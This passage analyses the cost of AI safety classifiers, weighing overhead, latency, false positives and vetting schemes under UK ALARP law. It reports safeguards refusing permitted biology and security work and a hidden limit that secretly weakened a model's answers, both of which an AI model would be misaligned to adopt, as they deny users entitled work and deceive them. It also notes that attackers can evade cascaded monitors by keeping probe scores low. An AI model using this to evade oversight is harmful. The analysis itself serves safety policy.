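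Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so Anthropic's newer system combines their scores to assess suspicious exchanges. But the stronger classifier runs only on exchanges the probe flags, so an attacker who learns to keep the probe's score low avoids it.

### From 23.7% to about 1%

Sharma and colleagues put the inference overhead of the first system at 23.7%. They estimated it from list prices and did not measure chip time. In a sample of 1,000 real requests, the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. The classifiers read all of this but write almost nothing. The guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the basis for the classifiers, cost $0.80 per million read. The overhead is therefore about

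(19,930 × 0.80) / (19,323 × 3 + 607 × 15) = 23.8%

which is within a tenth of a point of the published figure. Reading prompts accounts for 97% of it. List prices also include whatever profit the company makes on each model, so a developer applying the test would have to substitute its own costs.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report how much computing four systems use relative to their own version of the first one. The last column below converts these figures into overheads, assuming the first system still adds 23.7%.

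| System | Relative cost | Approximate overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The paper's headline claim of a 40-fold reduction compares the last system with the exchange classifier, since 150 divided by 3.5 is about 43. The reduction from the first system is about 29-fold, from 23.7% to 0.8%. The 0.8% agrees with the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Dividing 23.7% by 40 mixes the two baselines and gives an overhead that is too low. The same announcement also mentions a 50% increase in computing for the exchange classifier, which applies to the computing used by the safeguard, not by the model.

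The 1% is also specific to one model. Anthropic calculated it for traffic on Claude Opus 4, but ran its month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper to use. The same classifier takes a larger share of a cheaper model's costs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a formula for estimating the overhead of a cascade:

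*h* = *h*₁ + *f* × *h*₂

The total overhead is *h*₁ + *f* × *h*₂, where *h*₁ is the overhead of the first check, *h*₂ is the overhead the second would add if it ran on all traffic, and *f* is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second check. In the Sonnet 4.5 trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the second check. Using that share and the study's illustrative overheads of 0.1% for a probe and 25% for a fairly large classifier, the total is about 1.5%.

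The result depends heavily on *f*. If half the exchanges looked suspicious, the same cascade would add 12.6%. Questions about nerve agents are rare in ordinary traffic, so a chemical classifier can use very little computing. A classifier for hacking would escalate far more often on a model that people mainly use for programming.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on prompts that might seek help with cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work. They note that having a comparably capable model check every exchange could double the cost of serving. Their best probes made about as few errors as such a model at less than 1/10,000 of its cost. A cascade that referred uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly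 better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If checking every exchange would add 100% to the cost of serving, the cascade would add about 2%, close to Anthropic's figure. The error bars are wide, however, and the study covers only prompts, so checking answers too would add to the cost.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports a much higher figure, with safety reasoning taking as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. In biology, for example, a small, fast classifier picks out relevant content, and a model called Safety Reasoner then compares it with a written policy. If "total" includes the safety work itself, that work adds 19% to the computing used for everything else, which is close to OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring its training runs. But OpenAI does not name the launches, and it also uses Safety Reasoner to check images and video step by step as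 its models generate them, so the 16% may have little to do with text.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published classifier designs that appear to add 1–2% to computing, so a developer that counted 23.7% would be including more than the safeguard needs. To use the higher figure, the developer would first have to show that a cascade would not work on its own traffic.

### Checking before, during or after the answer

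The delay a classifier adds doesn't depend only on its computing cost. A classifier running on its own chips can add a quarter to the computing bill without delaying answers, while even a tiny one can delay every answer if the service waits for its result.

*SentGuard* (2026), which checks answers a sentence at a time, provides formulas for comparing the arrangements. Let *N* be the number of tokens in the answer, *v* the number the model writes per second, *M* the number of pieces the classifier checks, and *D* the time each check takes. The whole answer then takes

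- *N*/*v* + *D* if the classifier reads it once at the end;
- *N*/*v* + *M* × *D* if the model stops and waits after every piece;
- *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1) × Δ + *D* if the model keeps writing during the checks, where Δ is the amount by which a check takes longer than writing the next piece, or zero if it doesn't.

In *SentGuard*'s tests, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and a check took 36 milliseconds. The table assumes a model that writes 50 tokens a second and a prompt check that also takes 36 milliseconds. Times in the table run from the moment the model could start writing.

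| When the check runs | First word appears after | Answer is complete after |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.02 s | 3.20 s |
| On the prompt, before the model starts | 0.06 s | 3.24 s |
| On each piece, while the model waits | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| On each piece, while the model keeps writing | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |
| On the finished answer, before the user sees it | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |

Checking the answer only once it is finished adds little to the total time, but the user sees nothing for three seconds, and a long answer could take a minute to appear. Checking while the model writes avoids this wait. The classifier would fall behind only if the model wrote more than about 280 tokens a second.

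A prompt check need not cause any delay. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a small classifier can process the prompt at the same time as the main model, and will usually finish first. When checking answers, a separate classifier always runs at least one step behind the main model, whereas a probe produces its score as the model writes. A cascade delays only the exchanges that go to the second stage.

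If users see the answer as it is written, they may read something dangerous before the classifier has processed enough of it to stop it. Sharma and colleagues found that in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, the part already visible was harmful when the classifier cut the answer off. A developer could reduce this risk by holding back a few sentences, but users would wait longer for the first word.

### Measured delays

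Most available measurements of classifier delay are in the tens of milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds for a classifier that gives a one-token verdict, with 90% of checks finishing within about 60 milliseconds. *Protect* (2025) reports a median of 65 milliseconds for text. Its classifier returns the label before the explanation, so the service can act without waiting for the latter.

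Speed also matters while the model is writing. The classifiers in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) needed 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and the two models they guarded took 9.8 and 99.2 milliseconds to write a token, so the checks kept pace with both. The safeguard in *ADTGuard* (2026) did slow its model. With a 1,000-token prompt, it raised the time to the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds, which few people would notice. But it also slowed each later token, so a 1,024-token answer took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3.

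None of these figures comes from a frontier developer's own service. The *Persona Guardrail* times also exclude network delay, and its classifier reads at most 4,096 tokens, about a fifth the length of the average prompt in Anthropic's sample. A developer would need measurements from its own system.

### Agents that make many calls

An agent working on a long task may call the model hundreds of times, and each call usually has to finish before the next begins. The mean delay matters more here than the median, because a few slow checks can add noticeably to the total. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), one version of a prompt classifier had a median delay of 41 milliseconds and a mean of 53, while the slowest 1% of checks took at least 326. Over 200 calls, the mean gives a total delay of about 11 seconds, which is trivial for a task that lasts an hour.

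Slow checks delay an agent more when it starts many calls at once and needs all the answers before it can continue. With 100 simultaneous calls, there is a 63% chance that at least one is among the slowest 1%, so the agent would usually wait a third of a second at each such step. Slower text generation delays an agent more than these waits do. If the 12% increase reported in *ADTGuard* applied to an agent that spends an hour generating text, the task would take about seven minutes longer.

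Checking output while the model writes is also less useful for agents. In a chat, the service can stop a dangerous response mid-sentence. But if an agent has already sent a command to another computer, stopping the text does not undo the command. Each check must therefore finish before the command runs, which makes the delay unavoidable.

The developer cannot count the time users spend waiting as a cost. It can probably count the profit it loses if users leave because the service is slower. It can probably also count the cost of keeping chips busy for longer on each answer, unless the inference overhead already includes that chip time.

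### Building, testing and upkeep

Training a classifier takes little computing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts. If each were 1,000 tokens long, one training pass would cost about $2,800 at the per-token rate of the $400m model used earlier, even if the classifier were as large as that model.

Labour costs more than computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists 29 authors. If each had spent half a year on it, at $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the labour would have cost about $7m. This is only a rough guess, because some probably contributed much less time.

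Bounty payouts can understate the cost of red-teaming. For the first system, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for jailbreaks that worked across many questions, and paid out $95,000. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, so the payout came to about $20 an hour. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, the same work would have cost about $700,000. Anthropic later raised its top bounty from $15,000 to as much as $35,000. It also had to repeat the exercise for each new design, and participants sent nearly 1.7 million queries to the four systems in the table above.

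Some of the upkeep is unrelated to how accurately the classifier flags answers. During the first bounty programme, a fault in the service let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues conclude that a developer must test the service end to end and continue human red-teaming, because automated tests cover only a limited set of attacks.

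Probes depend on the guarded model's activations, so a developer who retrains the model must at least check the probe again and will probably have to refit it. This is usually cheap, but Kramár and colleagues found that training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. They avoided most of that expense by using probe designs that could be trained on short prompts and still worked on long ones.

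OpenAI's Safety Reasoner replaces some retraining with more computing during use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, it lets the company change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. New models often start with stricter policies and more computing, which OpenAI adjusts as it learns about the risks. The overhead at launch may therefore be higher than the average over a model's life. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that such reasoning can take a lot of time and computing, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better.

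### When a small percentage costs more than retraining

Write *K* for the fixed cost of building and maintaining a classifier, *h* for its inference overhead, *I* for yearly spending on inference and *T* for the model's remaining service life in years. The classifier then costs

*K* + *h* × *I* × *T*

If retraining costs *R*, the classifier becomes the more expensive option once *T* exceeds

(*R* − *K*) / (*h* × *I*)

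*I* should include only the models that need the classifier, and no developer appears to publish this figure. OpenAI's reported commitment of about $50bn for computing in 2026 is a rough upper limit for one company, but part of that goes to research and training. The table therefore uses an *I* of $5bn only as an illustration. It leaves out *K* and compares the running cost with two earlier estimates: $34m of computing for a large post-training stage on a model like GPT-4o, and $400m for a pretraining run like GPT-4.5's.

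| Inference overhead | Cost over six months | Time to reach $34m | Time to reach $400m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $25m | 8 months | 8 years |
| 6.6% | $165m | 5 weeks | 15 months |
| 19% | $475m | 13 days | 5 months |
| 23.7% | $593m | 10 days | 4 months |

An overhead of 1% costs $50m a year, more than the post-training stage. Without a fixed cost, the classifier's total cost exceeds that of post-training after about eight months. A fixed cost of $8m, roughly the labour and red-teaming above, shortens this to about six months. If *I* were $25bn, it would take less than two months even without the fixed cost. A new pretraining run still costs far more than a 1% classifier over any plausible service life, but not more than a classifier that adds 23.7%.

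Even the 1% classifier costs more within a day than a narrow fine-tune with a computing bill of $100,000. That comparison understates the cost of retraining, because it leaves out the tests and any capability regression. If the fine-tune also cost the developer $20m in lost profit, as in the earlier example, the classifier would have to run for almost five months to cost as much.

For a small developer, the fixed cost matters most. If it spends $50m a year on inference, a 1% overhead costs only $250,000 over six months, so it would save far more by adapting a published classifier than by speeding up its own.

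A developer short of chips may face a larger sacrifice than the formula gives, because computing used by a classifier cannot serve paying customers, and the income from those customers could exceed the cost of the chips. Under HSE's rules on lost output, the developer could claim the lost profit instead of that running cost if it had evidence that it was turning customers away.

The fall in overhead also affects whether the test requires a classifier. In the earlier example, an attack kills 1,000 people and does about $2.3bn of harm, and the disproportion factor is 10. If the overhead is 23.7%, which costs $593m over six months, the developer must add the classifier only if it lowers the chance of the attack in that period by at least 1 in 40. If the overhead is 1%, which costs $25m, a reduction of 1 in 940 is enough. A developer that had reasonably refused a classifier in early 2025 could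 therefore have been obliged to add one a year later, even though the danger had not changed. It would need to repeat the calculation whenever a cheaper design appeared.

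## False positives and access controls: costs that fall on users

The developer pays for the computing a classifier uses, but users bear most of the harm from its mistakes. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or diverts. If the nerve-agent classifier refuses a pharmacist's question about a pesticide, the pharmacist goes without an answer, and the developer may record no loss.

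### Why nearly every block is a mistake

Dangerous requests are so rare that even a good classifier mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day and one in a million is dangerous. If the classifier catches 95% of the 1,000 dangerous exchanges, it makes 950 correct blocks. If it refuses 0.05% of all exchanges, it makes 500,000 blocks in total, so

share of blocks that are correct = (dangerous share × share caught) / refusal rate = (0.000001 × 0.95) / 0.0005 = 0.19%

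The classifier blocks roughly 525 harmless exchanges for each dangerous one, so about 0.2% of its blocks are correct. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, it would block 3.8 million exchanges a day, and 0.025% of those blocks would be correct.

The 95% comes from a test in which Sharma and colleagues ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks against their first system. Other attacks may get through more often, but this has little effect on the share of blocks that are correct, because catching every dangerous exchange would only raise it from 0.19% to 0.2%. The assumed share of exchanges that are dangerous matters far more. If it were one in 10,000, 19% of the blocks would be correct.

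A classifier may still be useful when few of its blocks are correct, since 950 nerve-agent answers a day could do more harm than half a million interruptions. But a single flag is very weak evidence against a user, so a developer that closed accounts after one flag would punish an innocent person almost every time.

### What the published refusal rates measure

Anthropic's two papers on its Constitutional Classifiers report refusal rates from 44% down to 0.036%, but the figures do not all measure the same thing.

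| System | Refusal rate | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype from the first bounty programme | About 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version of the prototype | About 1.74% | Share of Claude.ai traffic |
| Version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points above the unguarded model | 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users |
| Later copy of the first design | 0.073% | Share of production traffic |
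| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Share of production traffic |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 0.036% | Share of production traffic |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 0.05% | Share of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month |

No participant in the first bounty programme completely broke the prototype with the 44% refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues had set it to favour robustness, and they acknowledge that this refusal rate was impractical. The red-teamers did not attack the improved version, so the study's best evidence of robustness comes from a system that refused too many requests to be sold.

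The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 conversations in 5,000, too few to distinguish from chance. It is also a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. If a conversation has eight exchanges and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 0.4% of conversations will contain a block. The two classifiers could therefore be almost equally disruptive, and applying 0.38% to a billion exchanges probably overstates the number of blocks.

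Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe their refusal rate of 0.05% as a large improvement on 0.38%. But their own copy of the first design refused 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. They measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. In actual use, a blocked user might rephrase the question and set off the classifier again, which could raise the rate.

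The developer also partly chooses the refusal rate, because lowering a classifier's threshold, the score at which it acts, catches more attacks but also more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that stopped the most jailbreaks within fixed limits. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate in a collection of public multi-turn conversations. A developer could set this limit higher for a more dangerous subject, but would then need to explain the choice.

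### Who gets blocked

Harmless requests resemble dangerous ones much more often in some jobs than in others. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals from their classifiers were more noticeable on chemistry questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe used alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

If 1% of exchanges concern chemistry or biology and all the false positives fall among them, an average false-positive rate of 0.05% means a rate of 5% in those subjects. A chemist who sends 20 such requests a day would then have about one blocked each day, while a novelist or an accountant might never be blocked. If all the false positives fell among just one exchange in 1,000, half of those exchanges would be blocked.

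Classifiers meant to stop hacking can also block legitimate requests from security researchers, because testing a system's defences involves the same steps as attacking it. To measure the effect on these users, a developer has to track refusals by subject and occupation, because a random sample of all traffic contains too few of them.

### Claude Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked almost every biology query. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic did this because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and because such a person can disguise the work as ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

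Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but it estimates that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months, so it accepted false positives instead. In the gross-disproportion test, the developer could have counted any profit it permanently lost through the delay, but it cannot count the time biologists lost when the classifier blocked their requests.

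In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted outside experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mostly helps healthcare professionals and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. The classifier still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

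Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, applies the 85% figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August announcement had applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general. Neither document gives the number of fallbacks before or after the change, so an outsider cannot work out how many remain.

Anthropic's definition of a false positive leaves out much of what researchers lose. It counts a false positive only when the classifier flags content outside its scope. A vaccine researcher's question about a virus is within that scope, so diverting it counts as correct, even though the researcher intends no harm. Under this definition, a developer could reduce its false positives just by adding more forbidden subjects to the classifier's scope.

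A change in policy can also make a classifier look more accurate. Anthropic expects the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 to interrupt users of its programming tool about 60% less often per session than those on Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities. A developer presenting such a figure to an inspector should separate the effect of better classification from the effect of permitting more activity.

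### The safeguard users could not see

Anthropic also weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 300,000 exchanges a day on a service handling a billion. Researchers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden withdrawal of access "appalling", and some critics saw it as an attempt to hold back competitors. Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible.

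Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it to find its limits. According to Anthropic, a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests and cause very few false positives. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

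Making the safeguard visible was still the better choice, because a hidden false positive can do users much more harm than a visible one. A researcher who sees a refusal can try another model at once. If the model instead gives a deliberately weakened answer, the researcher may spend days looking for a mistake in their own code or build something on bad advice, and the refusal rate doesn't measure either harm.

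The restriction would also be hard to justify as a safety measure under the Health and Safety at Work Act. Slowing a competitor's research does not by itself reduce a risk to anyone's health, so Anthropic would have to identify the harm that the slower research prevented.

### How fallback changes the cost of an error

When a classifier on Fable 5 fires, the service sends the request to a less capable Opus model and tells the user. If an answer from the main model is worth *V* to the user and one from the weaker model is worth *W*, a false positive costs

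- *V* if the service refuses the request;
- *V* − *W* if the service diverts it.

For a question about blood-test results, *W* may be almost as large as *V*. The difference grows as the work gets harder. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 completed 52.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, and that Opus 5 completed 29%. On tasks like these, a refusal takes away the user's 52.6% chance of success, while a fallback to Opus 5 reduces it by 23.6 percentage points. Fable 5, the earlier version, completed 24.7%, so its users lost little or nothing on this kind of work when the service switched them to Opus 5. The gap for Fable 5.1 may be wider than 23.6 points, because Anthropic tested it with its safeguards on, and when the safeguards intervened, an Opus model finished the task.

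Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as calling a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and reporting that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. Anthropic's launch announcement likewise put the average at less than 5% of sessions. But even 4% is high compared with the rates in the classifier papers. Reducing the harm from each error also makes it easier for a developer to accept more errors. If fallback halves the harm from each error and the developer then sets a threshold that triples the number of errors, the total harm to users rises by 50%.

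Fallback also protects the public only to the extent that the weaker model is safe. The developer in the nerve-agent case could use it if the weaker model lacked the dangerous chemistry or had its own safeguards. If the red team could get the same recipe from both models, diverting the conversation would not reduce the risk.

### Selling one model under different safeguards

An access control can exempt some harmless users from a classifier. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. OpenAI has similarly given a small group of testers first access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

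Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
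| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants describe their security work and prove who they are. An individual needs a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. An organisation seeking Red Team Access must also run background checks, control the devices its staff use and replace its access keys at least every seven days. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for a verifiable identity, an affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

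The developer pays staff to review these applications. Reviewing 10,000 a year, at two hours each and $100 an hour, would cost $2m. That looks cheap next to the $50m a year that a classifier with a 1% overhead costs in the earlier example, although reviews for the most dangerous abilities take longer. Anthropic conducts those for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Most users also have to let Anthropic retain their data, which a hospital or law firm may be unable to accept. Anthropic's planned alternative would keep the data on the customer's own cloud systems and leave any human review to the customer by default. Delay matters most to someone responding to an attack already under way, for whom even two days is too long. Anthropic also warns that, even after approval, its safeguards may block permitted work.

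Access controls exclude some legitimate users entirely. The cyber programme is not open to users on Anthropic's free plan. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates. At launch, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models, except for the first few participants in a new life-sciences programme. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement, and the company admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. A capable toxicologist who works alone would probably not qualify for any of these programmes.

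Checking users' credentials does not establish what they intend to do. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* describes five cases in which the company found activity that could support the development of biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic banned their accounts, though it said it could not assert that they meant any harm. Checking their employment would not have stopped them if they were dangerous, and if they were harmless, losing their accounts was a much worse false positive than having a question diverted. Vetting reduces the number of possible attackers and makes the rest easier to trace, but a developer still has to monitor approved users.

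The main advantage of access controls over retraining is that approved users keep the full model. If the developer trains nerve-agent chemistry out of the weights, neither a poisoner nor a laboratory working on antidotes can use it. With a classifier and a vetting scheme, the laboratory can continue its work and the developer keeps it as a customer. A developer could also retrain only the public model and keep serving the old weights to approved users, which makes this advantage smaller. But it would then have to run and test two sets of weights, and might leave chips idle whenever demand shifted between them. One model with adjustable safeguards will usually be cheaper.

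### Whether a user's lost work counts

The argument for leaving users' losses out of the calculation rests on three premises: that only the duty-holder's own costs count as sacrifice, that users bear the loss when an answer is blocked, and that losing an answer doesn't put anyone in danger. If all three are true, the time a laboratory loses when the model blocks its question doesn't count unless the laboratory takes its business elsewhere, and then only the developer's lost profit counts.

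HSE's rule against counting other people's costs is guidance on how it reads the law, and HSE accepts that the courts have the final say. Asquith spoke of the sacrifice involved in the measures without saying who must make it, so a developer could ask a court to count its users' trouble. The court would probably refuse, because Asquith was describing a computation that a mine owner makes before deciding what to do about its own mine, and it would be strange to let the owner rely on trouble that other people suffer.

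Users usually bear the cost, but in a few cases the developer does. The developer's own engineers use the model, and their lost time is an ordinary staff cost. Refunds for blocked requests are also a cost to the developer if its contracts require them. An inspector would want to know whether the developer had offered such refunds before it needed a reason to reject the classifier.

Lost profit is a poor measure of what users lose. Suppose biologists bring in 1% of a $2bn annual profit and a tenth of them leave because of a classifier. The developer may enter $2m as the cost, whatever happens to the research of those who leave or of those who stay and put up with the blocks. If blocks drive away people on a free plan, the developer loses no subscription income and saves the computing it would have spent on them. Those savings are deducted from the cost of the classifier, so losing these users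 makes it look cheaper.

The remaining premise, that losing an answer doesn't put anyone in danger, is false whenever the blocked user was trying to protect someone. Under HSE's rules on transferred risk, the loss then counts in the calculation again, as a change in safety.

### The blocked defender

Suppose a hospital's security engineer asks the model to confirm that a flaw in the hospital's network is exploitable, and the hacking classifier blocks the request. The engineer moves on to another task, and a month later an attacker uses the flaw to shut down the emergency department. The classifier was meant to prevent this sort of attack, so the developer has to subtract the added risk from the classifier's benefit.

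If the classifier prevents 12 such attacks a year but leaves open flaws that lead to three others, its net benefit is nine attacks prevented a year. The disproportion factor multiplies this net figure. With a factor of 10, each pound of harm caused by blocking a defender reduces the permitted spending by ten pounds, whereas the engineer's wasted time does not reduce it.

The size of the deduction depends on what the engineer would have done next. Many defenders can use another model or an ordinary scanning tool, but so can many attackers. The developer has to make the same assumption about both. If it credits the classifier only with stopping attackers who had no alternative, it cannot also assume that every blocked defender had none.

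The developer must also try to reduce the deduction before relying on it. If vetted access gave the model back to the defenders who would have prevented two of those three attacks, the net benefit would rise to 11. Allowing everyone to search for vulnerabilities while blocking exploits, as Anthropic now does, might reduce the deduction further.

The Act covers only health and safety, so purely financial harm doesn't count for or against the classifier. A false positive can cost someone defending an online shop a great deal of money without changing the result of the test, and stopping attacks that only steal from shops doesn't count as a benefit.

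### The blocked clinician

Now suppose a doctor is treating a farm worker poisoned by a pesticide that acts on the body much like a nerve agent. The doctor asks the model about an antidote, and the chemical classifier blocks the question. If a nerve-agent attack had poisoned the patient, the danger added by the block would come from the hazard the classifier is meant to reduce, and the developer would deduct it, as in the hospital case. A farm accident is a different hazard, so, as with the scaffold fans, the developer must control the new risk before comparing it with the one the classifier reduces.

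The order of these steps can change the answer. Suppose the classifier blocks 10,000 urgent clinical questions a year and one block in 5,000 leads to a death, so two people die a year. Suppose it also prevents one death a year on average by making an attack less likely, like the safety update in the earlier example. The classifier would then cause more deaths than it prevents. But if falling back to a weaker model and allowing questions about treatment resolved nine in ten blocks, the deaths would drop to 0.2 a year, and the classifier would prevent more deaths than it caused. Because the developer could have prevented most of the deaths from blocking, it can't use them as a reason to refuse the classifier.

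HSE compares a measure with the present situation, in which the model is in service and some doctors have come to rely on it. Refusing to help them therefore increases the danger to their patients, even if it only returns those patients to where they were a year earlier. A strict inspector might object that a refusal creates no risk because doctors still have textbooks and poison specialists, whereas a scaffold fan sends workers up to a dangerous height. That objection would be sound for a model nobody had used yet.

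Anthropic has acknowledged that its safeguards flagged medical questions and the work of cyberdefenders, but it has not reported how much harm followed. No other developer appears to have counted the patients or computer systems harmed because of a block. A developer that wanted to cite such harm in the test would have to collect the evidence, for example by asking a sample of blocked doctors and engineers what they did next.

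### Counting the wider loss

Even after these adjustments, the test leaves out a large social cost. A classifier that refused all of biology would cost a developer with few biologist customers almost nothing, yet it might delay a useful drug. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected to Fable 5's restrictions on AI research because, according to Goldman, he thought they would hinder people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. HSE's rules count reductions in risk to the wider community among a measure's benefits but exclude the costs that community bears.

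Counting users' losses can change the calculation substantially. Blocking 0.05% of a billion exchanges a day means about 182 million blocks a year. If each wastes $1 of the user's time, users lose $182m, while running a classifier with a 1% overhead costs $50m. For an attack that would kill 1,000 people and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must run that classifier if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by at least 1 in 470. Adding the users' losses to the cost would raise this threshold to about 1 in 100. If fallback cut the average loss to 25 cents, the threshold would be about 1 in 245.

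The best reason for leaving out users' losses is that the people at risk are often not the people who benefit. A chemical company cannot justify leaving out a safety valve by saying that its customers would lose cheap fertiliser, because the families living next to the plant would bear the risk. A nerve-agent attack would likewise kill people who had never used the model, and their claim to protection is stronger than users' claim to a faster answer.

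A model's future benefits are also hard to verify. A general-purpose model can contribute to almost any project, so a developer could credit it with future medicines and inventions at little risk of being proved wrong. The developer would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Specialists' estimates of the danger already differ by a factor of 1,000, and nobody can estimate the value of undiscovered drugs any better.

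But people can die when research is lost, and a safety rule that ignored those deaths would be hard to defend. The developer can count them when it can show how a particular block puts particular patients at risk, as with the poisoned farm worker. A general claim that medicine would advance more slowly is not enough. HSE's guidance leaves broader social judgements until regulations are proposed, when biologists and patients can argue their own case.

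Excluding users' losses from the test does not give the developer a reason to ignore them when designing a safeguard. If two classifiers reduce the risk equally and neither costs too much, the law lets the developer choose the one that wastes less of its users' time. Anthropic's August update suggests that a few weeks of work can remove many false positives. A developer that had not attempted such work could hardly call the blocking of doctors and defenders an unavoidable result of having a classifier.

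## Comparing the options: risk removed, starting point and order

Under British safety law, a developer choosing between a classifier and a retraining run cannot pick the cheaper one just because it works reasonably well. When several options are reasonably practicable, HSE requires the option or combination that leaves the lowest residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the measures are working. It says that the legal duty rules out "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". To choose the cheaper option, the developer has to show that the cost of the safer one is grossly disproportionate.

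A developer can use value for money to decide which safety measure to start with, but not to decide when it may stop. Suppose the expected harm from a model (its probability multiplied by its size) is $1,000m over the remaining service life. A keyword filter would remove $400m of this for $5m, and a trained classifier would remove $900m for $50m. The filter is better value, because it prevents $80 of harm for each dollar and the classifier prevents only $18. But the extra $45m spent on the classifier would prevent another $500m of harm, so the developer has to run the classifier.

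The same logic applies to documentation. Ireland also follows the rule in Edwards, and under the Commission for Energy Regulation's *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* (2013), written for the country's petroleum industry, a company has to justify only the measures it rejects. A developer that chose classifiers would therefore need to write much more about retraining than about classifiers.

### Whether retraining removes the hazard

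Safety engineers would rather remove a hazard than guard against it. ONR expects duty-holders to prefer eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. Among controls, it prefers engineered protection to administrative rules. For example, using a hydraulic fluid that cannot burn removes the need for a sprinkler, which might fail in a fire. *Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design* (Stephens and Round, 2017) compares several versions of this ranking. One from 1996 has seven levels. Avoiding the hazard by design comes first, safeguards that work without being triggered come fifth, those that have to activate come sixth, and operating procedures come last.

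Most retraining doesn't belong at the top of such a ranking, even though it changes the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledges that current safety training leaves a model's underlying capabilities unchanged, and that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only a few dozen, can undo the safety training. A model trained to refuse nerve-agent questions still has to recognise every dangerous request, so its refusal is an active safeguard even though it is stored in the weights.

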